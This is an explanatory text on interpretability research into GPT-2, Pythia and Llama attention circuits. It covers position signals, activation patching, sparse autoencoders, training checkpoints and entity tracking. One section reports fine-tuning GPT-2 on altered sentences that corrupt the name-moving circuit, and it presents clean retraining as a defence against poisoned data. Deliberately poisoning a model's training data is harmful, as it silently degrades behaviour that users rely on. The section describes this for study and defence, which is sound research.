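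The network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden numbers $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output because its weight is 0. The second is called dormant because it could change the output but is always 0. The third carries $x$ to the output.

Suppose the network is processing $x = 1$ and the donor is $x = 5$. The table shows what different patches do.

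| Patch | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along $v = (0.71, 0.71, 0)$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works even though $v$ involves only $h_1$ and $h_2$, which normally contribute nothing to the output. The donor has a larger component along $v$ than the original only because its $h_1$ is larger. The patch adds the difference along $v$, which raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2 each. The rise in $h_1$ has no effect, but raising $h_2$ to 2, a value no input to this network produces, adds 4 to the output.

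The same effect can occur in an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, an output matrix maps the layer's 3,072 hidden units to the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation don't affect the layer's output. The trained MLP direction had a component of length about 0.65 in those dimensions and one of about 0.75 in the rest. Only the first component clearly separates ABB from BAB sentences. Patching it alone did nothing, and patching the second alone lowered the logit difference by only 13.5%.

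To test whether the MLP holds the signal in a larger subspace that one direction can't capture, Makelov and colleagues trained 100-dimensional subspaces. Patching the MLP subspace lowered the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% when they split each direction into its connected and disconnected parts and patched both. The residual-stream subspace stayed about as effective after the same split, lowering the logit difference by 190% before and 200% after.

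Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer-8 MLP's weights with random ones, trained a direction in the random layer's activation, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the patch must work because of where the layer sits. The residual stream entering the layer already contains the position signal, and the layer's output can reach the name movers. They expect the same result in almost any unused MLP that lies between two communicating components.

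They recommend searching for the direction in the residual stream, because everything passed on at that token must go through the activation patched there. They also recommend checking any direction by some means other than its effect on the answer.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the MLP result as an ordinary fact about how networks spread information over many dimensions. Inputs make activations vary along certain lines, and there is no reason for those lines to be perpendicular to the dimensions that later layers ignore. A valid direction can therefore have a large component in those dimensions.

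They make the point with the same small network. The direction $h_3$, or (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is sound, splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with only the second piece gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is a fifth of the effect. By the test used to reject the MLP direction, $h_3$ would count as an illusion too.

This calculation depends on the length of the second piece, which is only about 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a vector of length 1. Rescaled to that length, the piece becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patched hidden numbers are (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, so $h_3$ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this example it removes it. The test still doesn't work, because the dormant mixture (0.71, 0.71, 0) now passes too. With only one output number,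 the readable part of any direction points along (0, 2, 1), so the test can't be used to distinguish a sound direction from a dormant one. Any argument for or against the test has to be based on GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also dispute that there was an effect to explain. They score a patch by how often it changes the answer to the one the hypothesis predicts. The MLP direction scored 4.2%, in a model that gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They had reached about 85% in earlier work on a different model and task, and they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any structure.

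Makelov and colleagues had already defended the logit measure. Four heads write the position signal and three read it, so one component will rarely flip the answer alone, but three that each removed half of the preference would flip it together. Mueller and colleagues, whose joint lead author Geiger also co-wrote the reply, later measured logits instead of counting flipped answers for this task in the MIB benchmark.

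Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the small network's axes turns the dormant mixture into the direction that carries the signal, and that the real MLP could contain two position subspaces that normally cancel out. They think such cancelling subspaces unlikely, and the random-weights experiment is good evidence for their view, since it is hard to see why a layer of random numbers would contain a meaningful pair of cancelling signals. Whatever the effect is called, a successful patch shows that a direction can steer the answer. Showing that the model normally uses that direction takes further evidence, which exists for the residual-stream direction. Geiger, who had criticised the paper, was a co-author of its 2024 conference version.

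### Finding the channel in the weights

Training a direction on the model's answers is what made the MLP result possible, so it helps to have a method that never looks at the answers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick describe one in *Talking Heads*. Singular value decomposition splits a head's OV matrix into 64 simpler matrices, one for each dimension of the head's channel:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

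Each component projects the residual stream onto $v_i$, scales the result by $s_i$ and writes it along $u_i$, so its output always lies on the line spanned by $u_i$.

A composition score measures how strongly components communicate. It multiplies the matrix an earlier head writes with by the matrix a later head reads with, then divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. A high score means that the later head reads the directions the earlier one writes. For whole heads, the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to work together did not reliably outscore random pairs, but for single components it showed clear outliers. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the head's average with name mover 9.9, and the other S-inhibition heads had similar outliers.

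Merullo and colleagues then deleted these components one at a time and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. Each deletion generally reduced this gap by 7 to 14%, but deleting head 7.3 alone, the weakest of the four in Wang and colleagues' tests, had little effect.

The most direct evidence comes from replacing the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's output vector. The vector comes from the weights, so it contains no information about the sentence. At one end of the range of multiples, head 9.9 avoided attending to the first name, and at the other end it avoided the second. This held whether the first name was the subject or the indirect object, so a given multiple helped the model in half of the sentences and hurt it in the other half. Random heads and other components did not have this effect. Evidently,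 a signal about position can control which name a name mover attends to without containing any information about the names themselves.

The method also found a two-dimensional channel from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads. In long strings of random tokens with some repeats inserted, the channel's two directions separated repeated tokens from unrepeated ones, so they carry a duplication signal. This fits the evidence from head 3.0's weights that its main role is to mark duplicates. But the method found no comparable outliers for the connection between previous-token and induction heads, which runs through keys.

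To guard against the dormant-route problem, Merullo and colleagues patched three one-dimensional subspaces of the inhibition channel between matched sentences. The logit difference fell by 97.5%, and 35% of answers flipped. This effect is weaker than that of the single trained direction in the residual stream, but the patch affects only part of the heads' output. They also took these directions from the weights, so no training process could have combined a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

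The approach is limited because it relied on Wang and colleagues' list to determine which heads to examine. It also needs a fixed QK matrix, which models with rotary position encodings don't have.

### Recall from lists

Merullo and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads were mainly active in ordinary web text in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong, such as after "serotonin, dopamine, and". This suggested that the heads help the model keep track of which items it has already used. The researchers tested this with a task they call the Laundry List, in which a prompt names some objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a shuffled order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

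GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows, and it tends to choose the last object whether or not that object is correct. The S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects in these prompts, just as they attend to the repeated name.

Scaling one component was enough to choose between two names, but in a list of objects it could only move head 9.9's attention to the first or last one. The researchers therefore varied three components together, trying every combination of 21 values for each. The resulting space divided into one region for each place in the list, with each additional object taking a wedge between the regions for the first and last. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became thin and started to break up.

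Setting the three components to the region that matched the correct answer's position in the list raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four objects.

The intervention requires knowing where the right answer is, so it can't be used to improve the model at the task in practice. It shows that the name movers can use the channel to select one of several items, and that at least some of the model's errors come from poor settings of the channel. The thinning regions could also explain why long lists are hard, although Merullo and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not test it separately. "Position" here most naturally means order in a list, but with one list format, an object's order and its distance from the start of the list increase together.

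### Before or after "and"

Both the trained directions and the weight components came from researchers who already knew they were looking for a position signal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need that starting point. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation $z$ as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction called a feature, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Researchers read the texts where a feature is active to work out what it represents.

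Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE for each layer of GPT-2 small on the concatenated outputs of that layer's twelve heads. A feature could therefore span several heads, and the size of its share in each head showed which heads produced it.

For the Mary and John sentences, researchers found features in layers 5 and 6 that are active on a repeated name and depend on whether the name first appeared before or after "and". When "John" is the repeated name, for example, these features distinguish "John and Mary" from "Mary and John". The induction heads are in these layers, and the S-inhibition heads read their output.

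This fits the possibility, left open by the six donor sentences, that the induction heads pass on the identity of the token after the first "John" ("and" in "John and Mary"). Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that amount to "this particular token comes next by induction". The one for "board", for example, is active whenever the current token was followed by "board" earlier in the text. A similar feature for "and" would be active at the second "John" in a BAB sentence and inactive in an ABB sentence, which would be enough for the S-inhibition heads to distinguish the two orders.

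A signal that marks whether a name comes before or after "and" would be neither an absolute index nor a distance. It would explain why longer openings hardly matter, because adding words at the front doesn't change which name comes before "and". In these sentences it matches the order of the names, since there is always one "and" between two names. It would differ from order in "Mary, John and Anna", where the first two names both precede "and", or in a sentence that joins the names with another word.

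The SAEs are less reliable for the S-inhibition heads themselves. Kissane and colleagues measured how much of the language model's performance remains when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Layer 8, which contains heads 8.6 and 8.10, scored lowest of the twelve layers, at 76%. The researchers could also interpret only 60% of 30 sampled features there, again the lowest share. The layer 8 SAE may therefore miss part of what those heads send.

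*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses a method between training for one signal and specifying none in advance. Its dictionaries contain features for three attributes that the researchers chose beforehand, which are the indirect object's name, the subject's name and the position. The S-inhibition heads influenced the queries of name mover 10.0 through their position and subject-name features, while their features for the indirect object's name had no significant effect. The indirect-object features of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 did affect those queries, which suggests that the layer-9 heads pass the answer they find to layer 10.

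This matches the two signals in Wang and colleagues' formula. But Kissane and colleagues found that, on the route from head 8.6 to head 9.9, an S-inhibition head sometimes also promotes the indirect object's name. The results concern different name movers, so both may be right.

### Scores by method

Mueller and colleagues compared several methods of isolating the name and position signals on the same data. Their simple causal model treats the subject's name and its position as separate variables and predicts the logit difference from them with a fitted formula. For each variable, a method had to find features in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads that, when patched from a donor prompt, change the logit difference as the formula predicts for that variable alone. For example, reversing only the position should give a logit difference of 0.048 − 2.005 + 0.768, or about −1.19.

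The score is again the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Method | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, with 32 trained dimensions | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Trained selection of the heads' raw output coordinates | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Trained selection of principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads, best subset | 2.45 | 2.82 |

Principal components are the directions along which the outputs vary most. All three methods that work within heads outperform the best selection of whole heads, so the position and name signals share heads and are at least partly separable within them. The gain from DAS is much larger for the name (26%) than for position (10%). For position, the three methods perform almost equally well.

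Patching a single direction in the residual stream can reverse the model's preference, but even the best position score corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 logits. These results are compatible because a patch that pushes too far towards "John" counts as a success when measured by the fall in logit difference, but increases the squared error.

The benchmark has no SAE score for this task. On its other tasks, which used larger models, selecting SAE features generally worked no better than selecting raw coordinates. The finding about "and" is therefore a hypothesis about what the signal contains, and nobody has scored it against the trained directions on these sentences.

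## The same heads on other prompts, tasks and training checkpoints

Nearly all the evidence for the position signal comes from running one kind of sentence through a fully trained model. Passing on the location of the repeated name is a good description of what the S-inhibition heads do on these sentences, but it may not describe what they do elsewhere. Researchers have since looked at prompts that break the pattern, a task about colours, and models partway through training.

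### When both names repeat

The crossing-out procedure that Wang and colleagues attribute to GPT-2 small gives no answer when both names occur twice, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to". The model preferred the giver's name in 23.4% of such prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary sentences, so the extra "Mary" clearly interferes. But the model still preferred the other name in more than three quarters of them, which the procedure can't explain.

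The position signal offers a partial explanation. The S-inhibition heads collect it at the giver's name, so they send the location of the giver's earlier mention. The second "Mary" may also be marked as a repeat, but the mark matters only if some head at "to" reads it. If this explanation is right, the model's rule is closer to "avoid the person who is giving" than to "avoid every name that occurs twice".

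The same is true of an incidental repeat, such as when "John and Mary went to Cedar Park" becomes "John and Mary went to Mary Park". The duplicate-token heads attend from the park's "Mary" back to the person about as strongly as they do for a repeated giver. The S-inhibition heads mostly keep attending to the giver's name, and the model's preference for "Mary" falls only slightly. The model evidently has the information that "Mary" has occurred before, but its answer hardly depends on it. The attention patterns don't fully prove this, because some S-inhibition heads shift part of their attention to the park's name.

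The 26 heads of the circuit, run on their own, do far better than the full model when both names repeat, and most of them keep their usual roles. The way Wang and colleagues defined the circuit is probably enough to produce this improvement. They included each head only at particular positions, which gives about 1.1% of all possible pairs of head and position. The duplicate-token heads are included only at the giver's name. At the second "Mary", the cut-down model uses their average outputs from sentences in which no name repeats. It therefore omits a step that the full model performs, marking "Mary" as a repeat, and avoids the resulting interference.

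### Colours instead of names

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same heads in Colored Objects, a task unrelated to giving. Each prompt lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. A solved example comes first, to show the model that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 small does badly at this task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers.

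Repeating the names experiment on the larger GPT-2 Medium revealed heads in all the same roles, including three inhibition heads, 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13. The model preferred the right name in all 1,000 test sentences. On Colored Objects, it always answered with one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues then path patched both tasks and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the resulting 32 heads, 25 (78%) were shared between the two tasks. For comparison, they traced a third task, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. Four of that circuit's 18 components also appeared in the Colored Objects circuit, and three appeared in the names circuit. They admit that they have no exact way to measure overlap, but the gap between 78% and about 20% is so wide that the choice of measure probably matters little.

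The early steps are the same in both tasks. In Colored Objects, when the question repeats "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads attend from it to the first "pencil" or to the token just after it. In the names task, inhibition heads then carry the result to the end of the prompt, and the mover heads attend less to the repeated name. In Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads (11.6, 11.7, 12.15 and, less strongly, 13.3) do this instead, attending from the final colon to the second "pencil" and to the word "color". The mover heads then use what the content gatherer heads wrote to choose which colour to attend to, rather than which name to avoid.

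To check the gatherers' role, Merullo and colleagues blocked their attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours, whereas doing the same to random sets of three heads left it at 49.9%. Patching earlier heads into the gatherers' values at the second "pencil" had the largest effect, so the gatherers, like the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, attend to a repeated word and pass on something that earlier heads wrote there.

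The object's name isn't enough to find its colour. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its representation at "blue" contains nothing about the pencil that follows, and a query for "pencil" would not match it. The gatherers need to send either the position of the first "pencil", in some form, or the colour itself. They could have sent the colour if a previous-token head copied "blue" onto "pencil" and a duplicate-token head copied it from there to the question. The patching experiments don't distinguish between sending a position and sending the colour, so Colored Objects is good evidence that the same heads detect the repeated word in both tasks, but weaker evidence that they send a position in both.

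### Forcing the inhibition heads to attend

The inhibition heads are also active in the Colored Objects task, but they don't help. They attend to the colours on the list and to the answer in the solved example, with no preference for the wrong colours. Patching in their outputs from other prompts improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. This attention doesn't depend on a repeated word, so "sends the position of the duplicate" is too narrow a description of these heads.

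To see what would happen if the heads attended to the right places, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Head 19.1 is a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
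| All four | 93.7% |

The combined intervention caused no new mistakes. The 93.7% is partly due to the negative mover head, which acts directly on the scores of the colours, so 81.5% better measures what inhibition can do. As expected from the names circuit, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right one rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

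The researchers have to know the answer to choose where to point the heads, so this doesn't offer a way to improve the model, but it does give evidence about what the heads send. In the forced version of Colored Objects, the inhibition heads attended to "black" and "yellow", which the question doesn't repeat, so the heads had no earlier mention to point to. The mover heads still attended less to both words. The inhibition heads must therefore have sent something that identifies the attended word, either by its content or by its position. Because the intervention changes only the attention pattern, it can't distinguish between the two.

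In general, these heads might be better described as passing the mover heads information about what to avoid, which they read from whatever earlier layers have stored at the token they attend to. In the names task, the useful information stored at the second "John" happens to be the position of the first.

Of the three heads, only 12.3 writes against the word it attends to. It does so in both tasks, so part of its output is a token signal with the sign reversed. Merullo and colleagues found its direct effect on the scores too small to account for the gain in accuracy. In the names task, head 19.1 attends only to the second "John" and directly lowers the score of "John". It has the largest effect on the logit difference of any head. Its counterparts in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" and hurt the model's performance. Several heads in GPT-2 Medium therefore attend to the same repeated name, but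 19.1 mainly passes on the name itself, negated, while others work by redirecting attention.

Merullo and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 Medium can't use its inhibition heads on the colours task because the signal they need may arrive too late. The gatherer heads that identify which object the question is about are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. A larger model, with more layers in which to repeat the step, might not have this problem. The researchers did not test the idea.

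### Models that get worse before they get better

Some developers release checkpoints from partway through training, which let researchers watch these heads form. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) followed the names task through 15 training runs, covering two model families, three sizes and nine variants that differ in random seed, data order or starting weights. Early in training, accuracy fell below chance because the models preferred "John", the repeated name, but it later recovered.

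One of the models was Pythia-160M, from a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. During its dip, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could tell with 99% accuracy whether the second name was a repeat, using the activation at that name, but the model itself was right on 41% of sentences. As the title suggests, the model seems to detect the repeat but not to have learned to act on it yet.

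The probe result is weaker than it looks, because the same kind of probe reached about 89% on a model with random weights, which hasn't learned to detect repeats. Training added only about ten points. Even random attention mixes some of the first "John" into the second, which is probably enough for a probe to pick up. A probe also finds whatever direction best separates the two cases, and the heads may not use that direction. Information can therefore be present at a position throughout the computation without affecting the answer.

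Patching tests more directly whether the model uses this information. Replacing the state at the second "John" with one from a sentence where the second name was not a repeat raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after recovery. The original state at that position therefore hurts the model at first and helps it later. Patching a different position as a control changed the logit difference by exactly zero. If that position comes before the second name, the result had to be zero, because the two sentences are identical up to that point and a model that reads left to right must have identical activations there.

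Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, ran stricter controls on the same effect. They replaced the state at the second "John" with either the state from a matched sentence with a different giver or a random vector of the same length. They then put random vectors at other positions. The table gives the change in the logit difference for Pythia-160M at its lowest point (step 2,000 of 143,000, where accuracy was 31.7%) and at the end of training.

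| State replaced | Replacement | At the low point | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | from a matched sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John" | random vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John" | random vector | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary" | random vector | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first "John" | random vector | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The sign changes only at the second "John", so the reversal is specific to that position. But the first two rows are nearly identical, which weakens the case that duplication explains it. A random vector removes the repeat, the name and everything else at once, so if it has the same effect as a careful swap, the experiment shows that the state at the second "John" matters, but not which part of it. Dahiya and Blondin draw the same conclusion and don't claim to have found a duplication signal.

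The dip appeared in all nine variant runs examined, with accuracy falling below chance, to 27.7% on average. It also appeared on 34 hand-written sentences with varied syntax, where the 160M model's accuracy was 2.9% and the patch at the second name still changed sign. At the low point, the 160M model gave "John" a probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and on nearly 99% of prompts its most likely next word was neither name. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout.

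### Copying first, suppression later

Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip to heads that copy the name. They selected a set of heads on one group of prompts. On other prompts, they replaced the output of each of the same heads at the end of the sentence with its average over sentences without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference in all four models they tested, by between 0.18 and 0.80. To test whether the heads carry the name, they replaced only the value vectors these heads read at the first "John" with those from a sentence that had another name there. In every model, this moved the heads' contribution towards the substituted name.

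Unlike the S-inhibition heads, these heads pass on the name they attend to. With two mentions of "John" to copy from, the model favours that name. Dahiya and Blondin can't explain why training produces copying first, but one possibility they raise is that suppression is only useful once there is a copied name to suppress.

Suppression develops soon afterwards. The head whose removal from the finished 160M model most weakens the preference for "Mary" gave the second "John" 0.9% of its attention at the low point, 85% a thousand steps later, and 93% by the end of training. Removing it from the finished model lowers the logit difference by 2.66 from 3.79, though the model still gets 78% of sentences right. In *Detection Without Suppression*, the S-inhibition heads likewise had no large measurable effect during the dip, but eventually contributed 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the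 name movers.

This head may not do quite what the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small. Its output strongly lowers the final score for the word "John", which is a token signal like the one from GPT-2 Medium's head 19.1. The measurement covers only the name, so it doesn't show whether the head also sends a location.

Dahiya and Blondin's transplant experiment is the most informative about whether the head is present and whether the model uses it. They copied the head's query, key, value and output weights from the fully trained model into the early model and changed nothing else.

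| Model | Logit difference before | After the transplant | Share of the eventual gain | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35% | 69% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 68% | 89% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 41% | 81% |

The transplanted head reads the early model's own activations. Since it reverses the model's preference, those activations must already contain much of the information it needs, and the early model lacked a head to read it. This is better evidence than the 99% probe that usable information was present, because the model later develops this head itself. But the head may not need much information. It has to pick out the second "John" and push the prediction away from that name, and it could do both using cues other than a record of the first "John".

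The order of events seems to generalise, at least loosely. When Dahiya and Blondin intervened on the first MLP, two independently trained GPT-2 models showed the same early harm and later benefit from repetition. In OLMo-1B, a model from a third family, the patch at the second name changed the logit difference by +0.045 early on, a real but very small effect, and by −5.14 at the end. The detailed account of copying and suppression is based on the three Pythia models.

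### What fine-tuning does to the heads

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sets of 6,360 sentences. One set had ordinary sentences from the names task. In the others, they changed a single name.

| Training sentence after "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden," | Result |
|---|---|
| "Mark gave flowers to Rebecca" (unchanged) | Logit difference rises from 3.55 to 11.56 after three passes through the data |
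| "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" | Many names get similar scores, and the S-inhibition heads suppress both names in the sentence |
| "Mark gave flowers to Mark" | Logit difference falls to −11.06 after five passes, and the S-inhibition heads have almost no effect |
| "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca" | No significant change to the circuit |

Fine-tuning on ordinary sentences strengthened the existing circuit. Some new heads joined it, but they duplicated existing roles, and the original heads still produced most of the logit difference. After 100 passes that difference was 26.83, and heads from outside the original circuit accounted for only about 0.4 of it. Even the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit, got stronger. Putting the fine-tuned heads' attention patterns into the original model improved its performance, so at least part of the change is in where the heads attend.

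With "Stephanie" and other random names as answers, the model initially kept a slight bias towards the correct name. In one example after three passes, "Mary" led "Elizabeth" by 0.3 logits, making it about 35% more likely. Chhabra and colleagues trace the damage to the S-inhibition heads, whose attention shifted so that they steered the name movers away from both names in the sentence instead of only the repeated one. That makes sense if neither name is ever the answer.

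When the repeated name was the right answer, the name movers began to favour it. The S-inhibition heads still biased the name movers' queries a little, but removing them made no significant difference. The result would look the same if these heads were still sending a location that the name movers no longer acted on.

Replacing the giver's name with "Tim" did not change the circuit, even though it removes the repeated name. Chhabra and colleagues leave the reason for future work. A likely one is that training on these sentences never penalises the model for avoiding repeated names, so nothing pushes the heads to change.

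Further training on ordinary sentences restored both corrupted models' performance within a few passes, and the name movers and S-inhibition heads returned to their old roles. Chhabra and colleagues call this recovery neuroplasticity and suggest clean retraining as a defence against poisoned data. It is unclear whether the old mechanism survived the corruption or the models learned it again, because training on the same sentences also strengthens the mechanism in an undamaged model.

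## Entity tracking: heads that pass on the position of the queried box

The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small pass on a location so that later heads can avoid it, but larger models also have heads that do this so that later heads can attend to the location. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a group of these heads in Llama-7B, which has 1,024 heads in total, while studying entity tracking, the ability to remember which properties a text has given to which things.

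Each prompt describes seven boxes with one object in each. A prompt might begin "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and end with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The labels are random letters, every object is a single token, and no object moves between boxes. The list names the object before the box, while the question names the box first, so an induction head at the second "F" can't solve the task. It would copy the token after the first "F", which is a comma.

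Llama-7B answers with an accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.14 for a guess among the seven objects.

### Four groups of heads

Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the answer with path patching, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2 small. Their donor prompts had different objects, labels and questions, and they kept the routes whose replacement most reduced the probability of the correct object. This gave 90 heads. They then dropped any head that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance when some of its neighbours were missing, which left 72. They count a head once for each token position where it acts, so the 72 entries cover 67 different heads. Head 11.23 (head 23 of layer 11) appears in three of the four groups.

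When every other head is mean-ablated and the MLPs are left in place, the 72 heads also reach 0.66. Ten random circuits of the same size averaged 0.00, but this comparison is weak because a score below chance suggests that ablating nearly all the important heads breaks the model altogether.

The first group to act is the *structure readers*, five heads that operate at the first mention of the queried label, the "F" in "The apple is in Box F". They attend to tokens in the same segment and write to the label's position information that the next group reads through value composition. Prakash and colleagues couldn't establish what this information is, so they named the group after its attention pattern.

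The 20 *position detectors* attend from the second "F", in the question, to the first "F". They collect information about the correct object's position and write it at the second "F", where the next group of heads reads it, again through value composition.

The seven *position transmitters* act at the final "the", where the model has to answer. They attend to the second "F", two tokens back, and mostly send the position of "apple". Their output changes the queries of the last group of heads (query composition). An attention plot alone would suggest that they copy the letter so that a later head can look for a box called F.

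The 40 *value fetchers* also act at the final "the". Their queries now contain the position signal, so they attend to "apple" at its own position in the list and copy it to the output, much as the name movers copy "Mary". The two mentions of "F" are needed only to find "apple".

Like the S-inhibition heads, the transmitters act at the last token and read a position that earlier heads stored at a repeated token. Because Llama-7B uses rotary encodings, any position information at the second "F" must come from an earlier component.

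Prakash and colleagues also checked this route by blocking all heads at one token from attending to another, then lifting the block one layer at a time. The last token had to attend to the label in the question in earlier layers and to the right object in later ones. Blocking attention to a random position did not hurt performance. The label in the question had to attend to the label's first mention.

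The model depends on some groups much more than others. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy after removing one group from the full model and from the 72-head circuit.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Full model without it | Circuit without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 8–12 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 1–13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 11–19 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
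| Value fetchers | 40 | 14–29 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Removing seven transmitters cuts the full model's accuracy by about two thirds, to 0.23. The same removal leaves the circuit with almost no accuracy, so some other heads in the full model can do part of the transmitters' work. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is incomplete and suggest backup heads, like those in GPT-2 small, as one reason.

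The heads' layers also complicate the four-step chain. The earliest structure readers are in layer 8. Eight of the 20 detectors are in layer 8 or below, too early to read the structure readers' output, so they must read something else at the first "F".

### A trained mask over the heads

Path patching shows which heads matter and how they connect, but not what information they pass on. To find that out, Prakash and colleagues used Desiderata-based Component Masking, a method introduced in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023). A desideratum specifies how the answer should change under patching if a component carries a certain kind of information. It consists of many triples, each with a prompt to run, a donor prompt and a target answer.

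The method searches for the set of heads that meets the requirement. Each head gets a number $w$ between 0 and 1, and its output during the run becomes

$$w\,v + (1-w)\,v_{\text{donor}}$$

where $v$ is the head's own output and $v_{\text{donor}}$ is its output on the donor prompt. At $w = 1$ the head is left alone, and at $w = 0$ it is fully patched. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

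$$-\,\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + \lambda \sum (1 - w)$$

The first term rewards a higher score for the target answer, and the second adds a small penalty for every head patched. Davies and colleagues rounded each $w$ to 0 or 1 after training to get an on-off mask, and found that the rounding usually made little difference.

Training the numbers together helps because several heads may carry the same signal, in which case patching only one of them may change nothing. Testing every combination would be feasible for seven transmitters (127 subsets) but not for 40 value fetchers (about a trillion).

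A badly chosen requirement can lead the method to the wrong components, as Davies and colleagues found in LLaMA-13B. They gave the model the values of two variables, asked for the sum or difference, and looked for the components that fetch the value of $x$. They first required only that patching from a prompt with a different $x$ produce that prompt's answer. The resulting mask did this in 93% of test cases, but it consisted of MLPs in the middle and later layers, which probably write the finished result. Patching the same components from a prompt with a different operation should not have changed the answer, but it left the answer unchanged in only 11% of cases. When they trained on both requirements, the mask selected nine attention heads and one MLP, with scores of 84% and 82%. The same ten components also worked for multiplication, which the training had not included.

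### The third box

For the box task, Prakash and colleagues wrote three requirements, one each for the object, the label and the position. In a shortened example with three boxes, the prompt being run puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, then asks what Box X contains, so the unpatched answer is "document". The donor prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and its question varies. The table shows the expected answer after patching, which depends on what the patched heads carry.

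| Donor's question | If they carry the object | If they carry the label | If they carry the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B contains the | cup | no Box B to find | pot |
| Box Y contains the | no object to carry | pot | no position to carry |
| Box C contains the | computer | no Box C to find | cross |

The last row shows the test for position. The donor's answer is "computer", the third object in its list. If the patched heads carry the word itself, the model should output "computer", even though the original prompt doesn't contain it. If they carry the letter C, the later heads have no Box C to attend to, so no particular answer is expected. If they carry the queried object's position, the later heads should attend to the third object in the original list, and the model should output "cross". That word doesn't appear in the donor and isn't the right answer to the original question,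 so the only obvious way to get it is to combine the donor's position with the original list.

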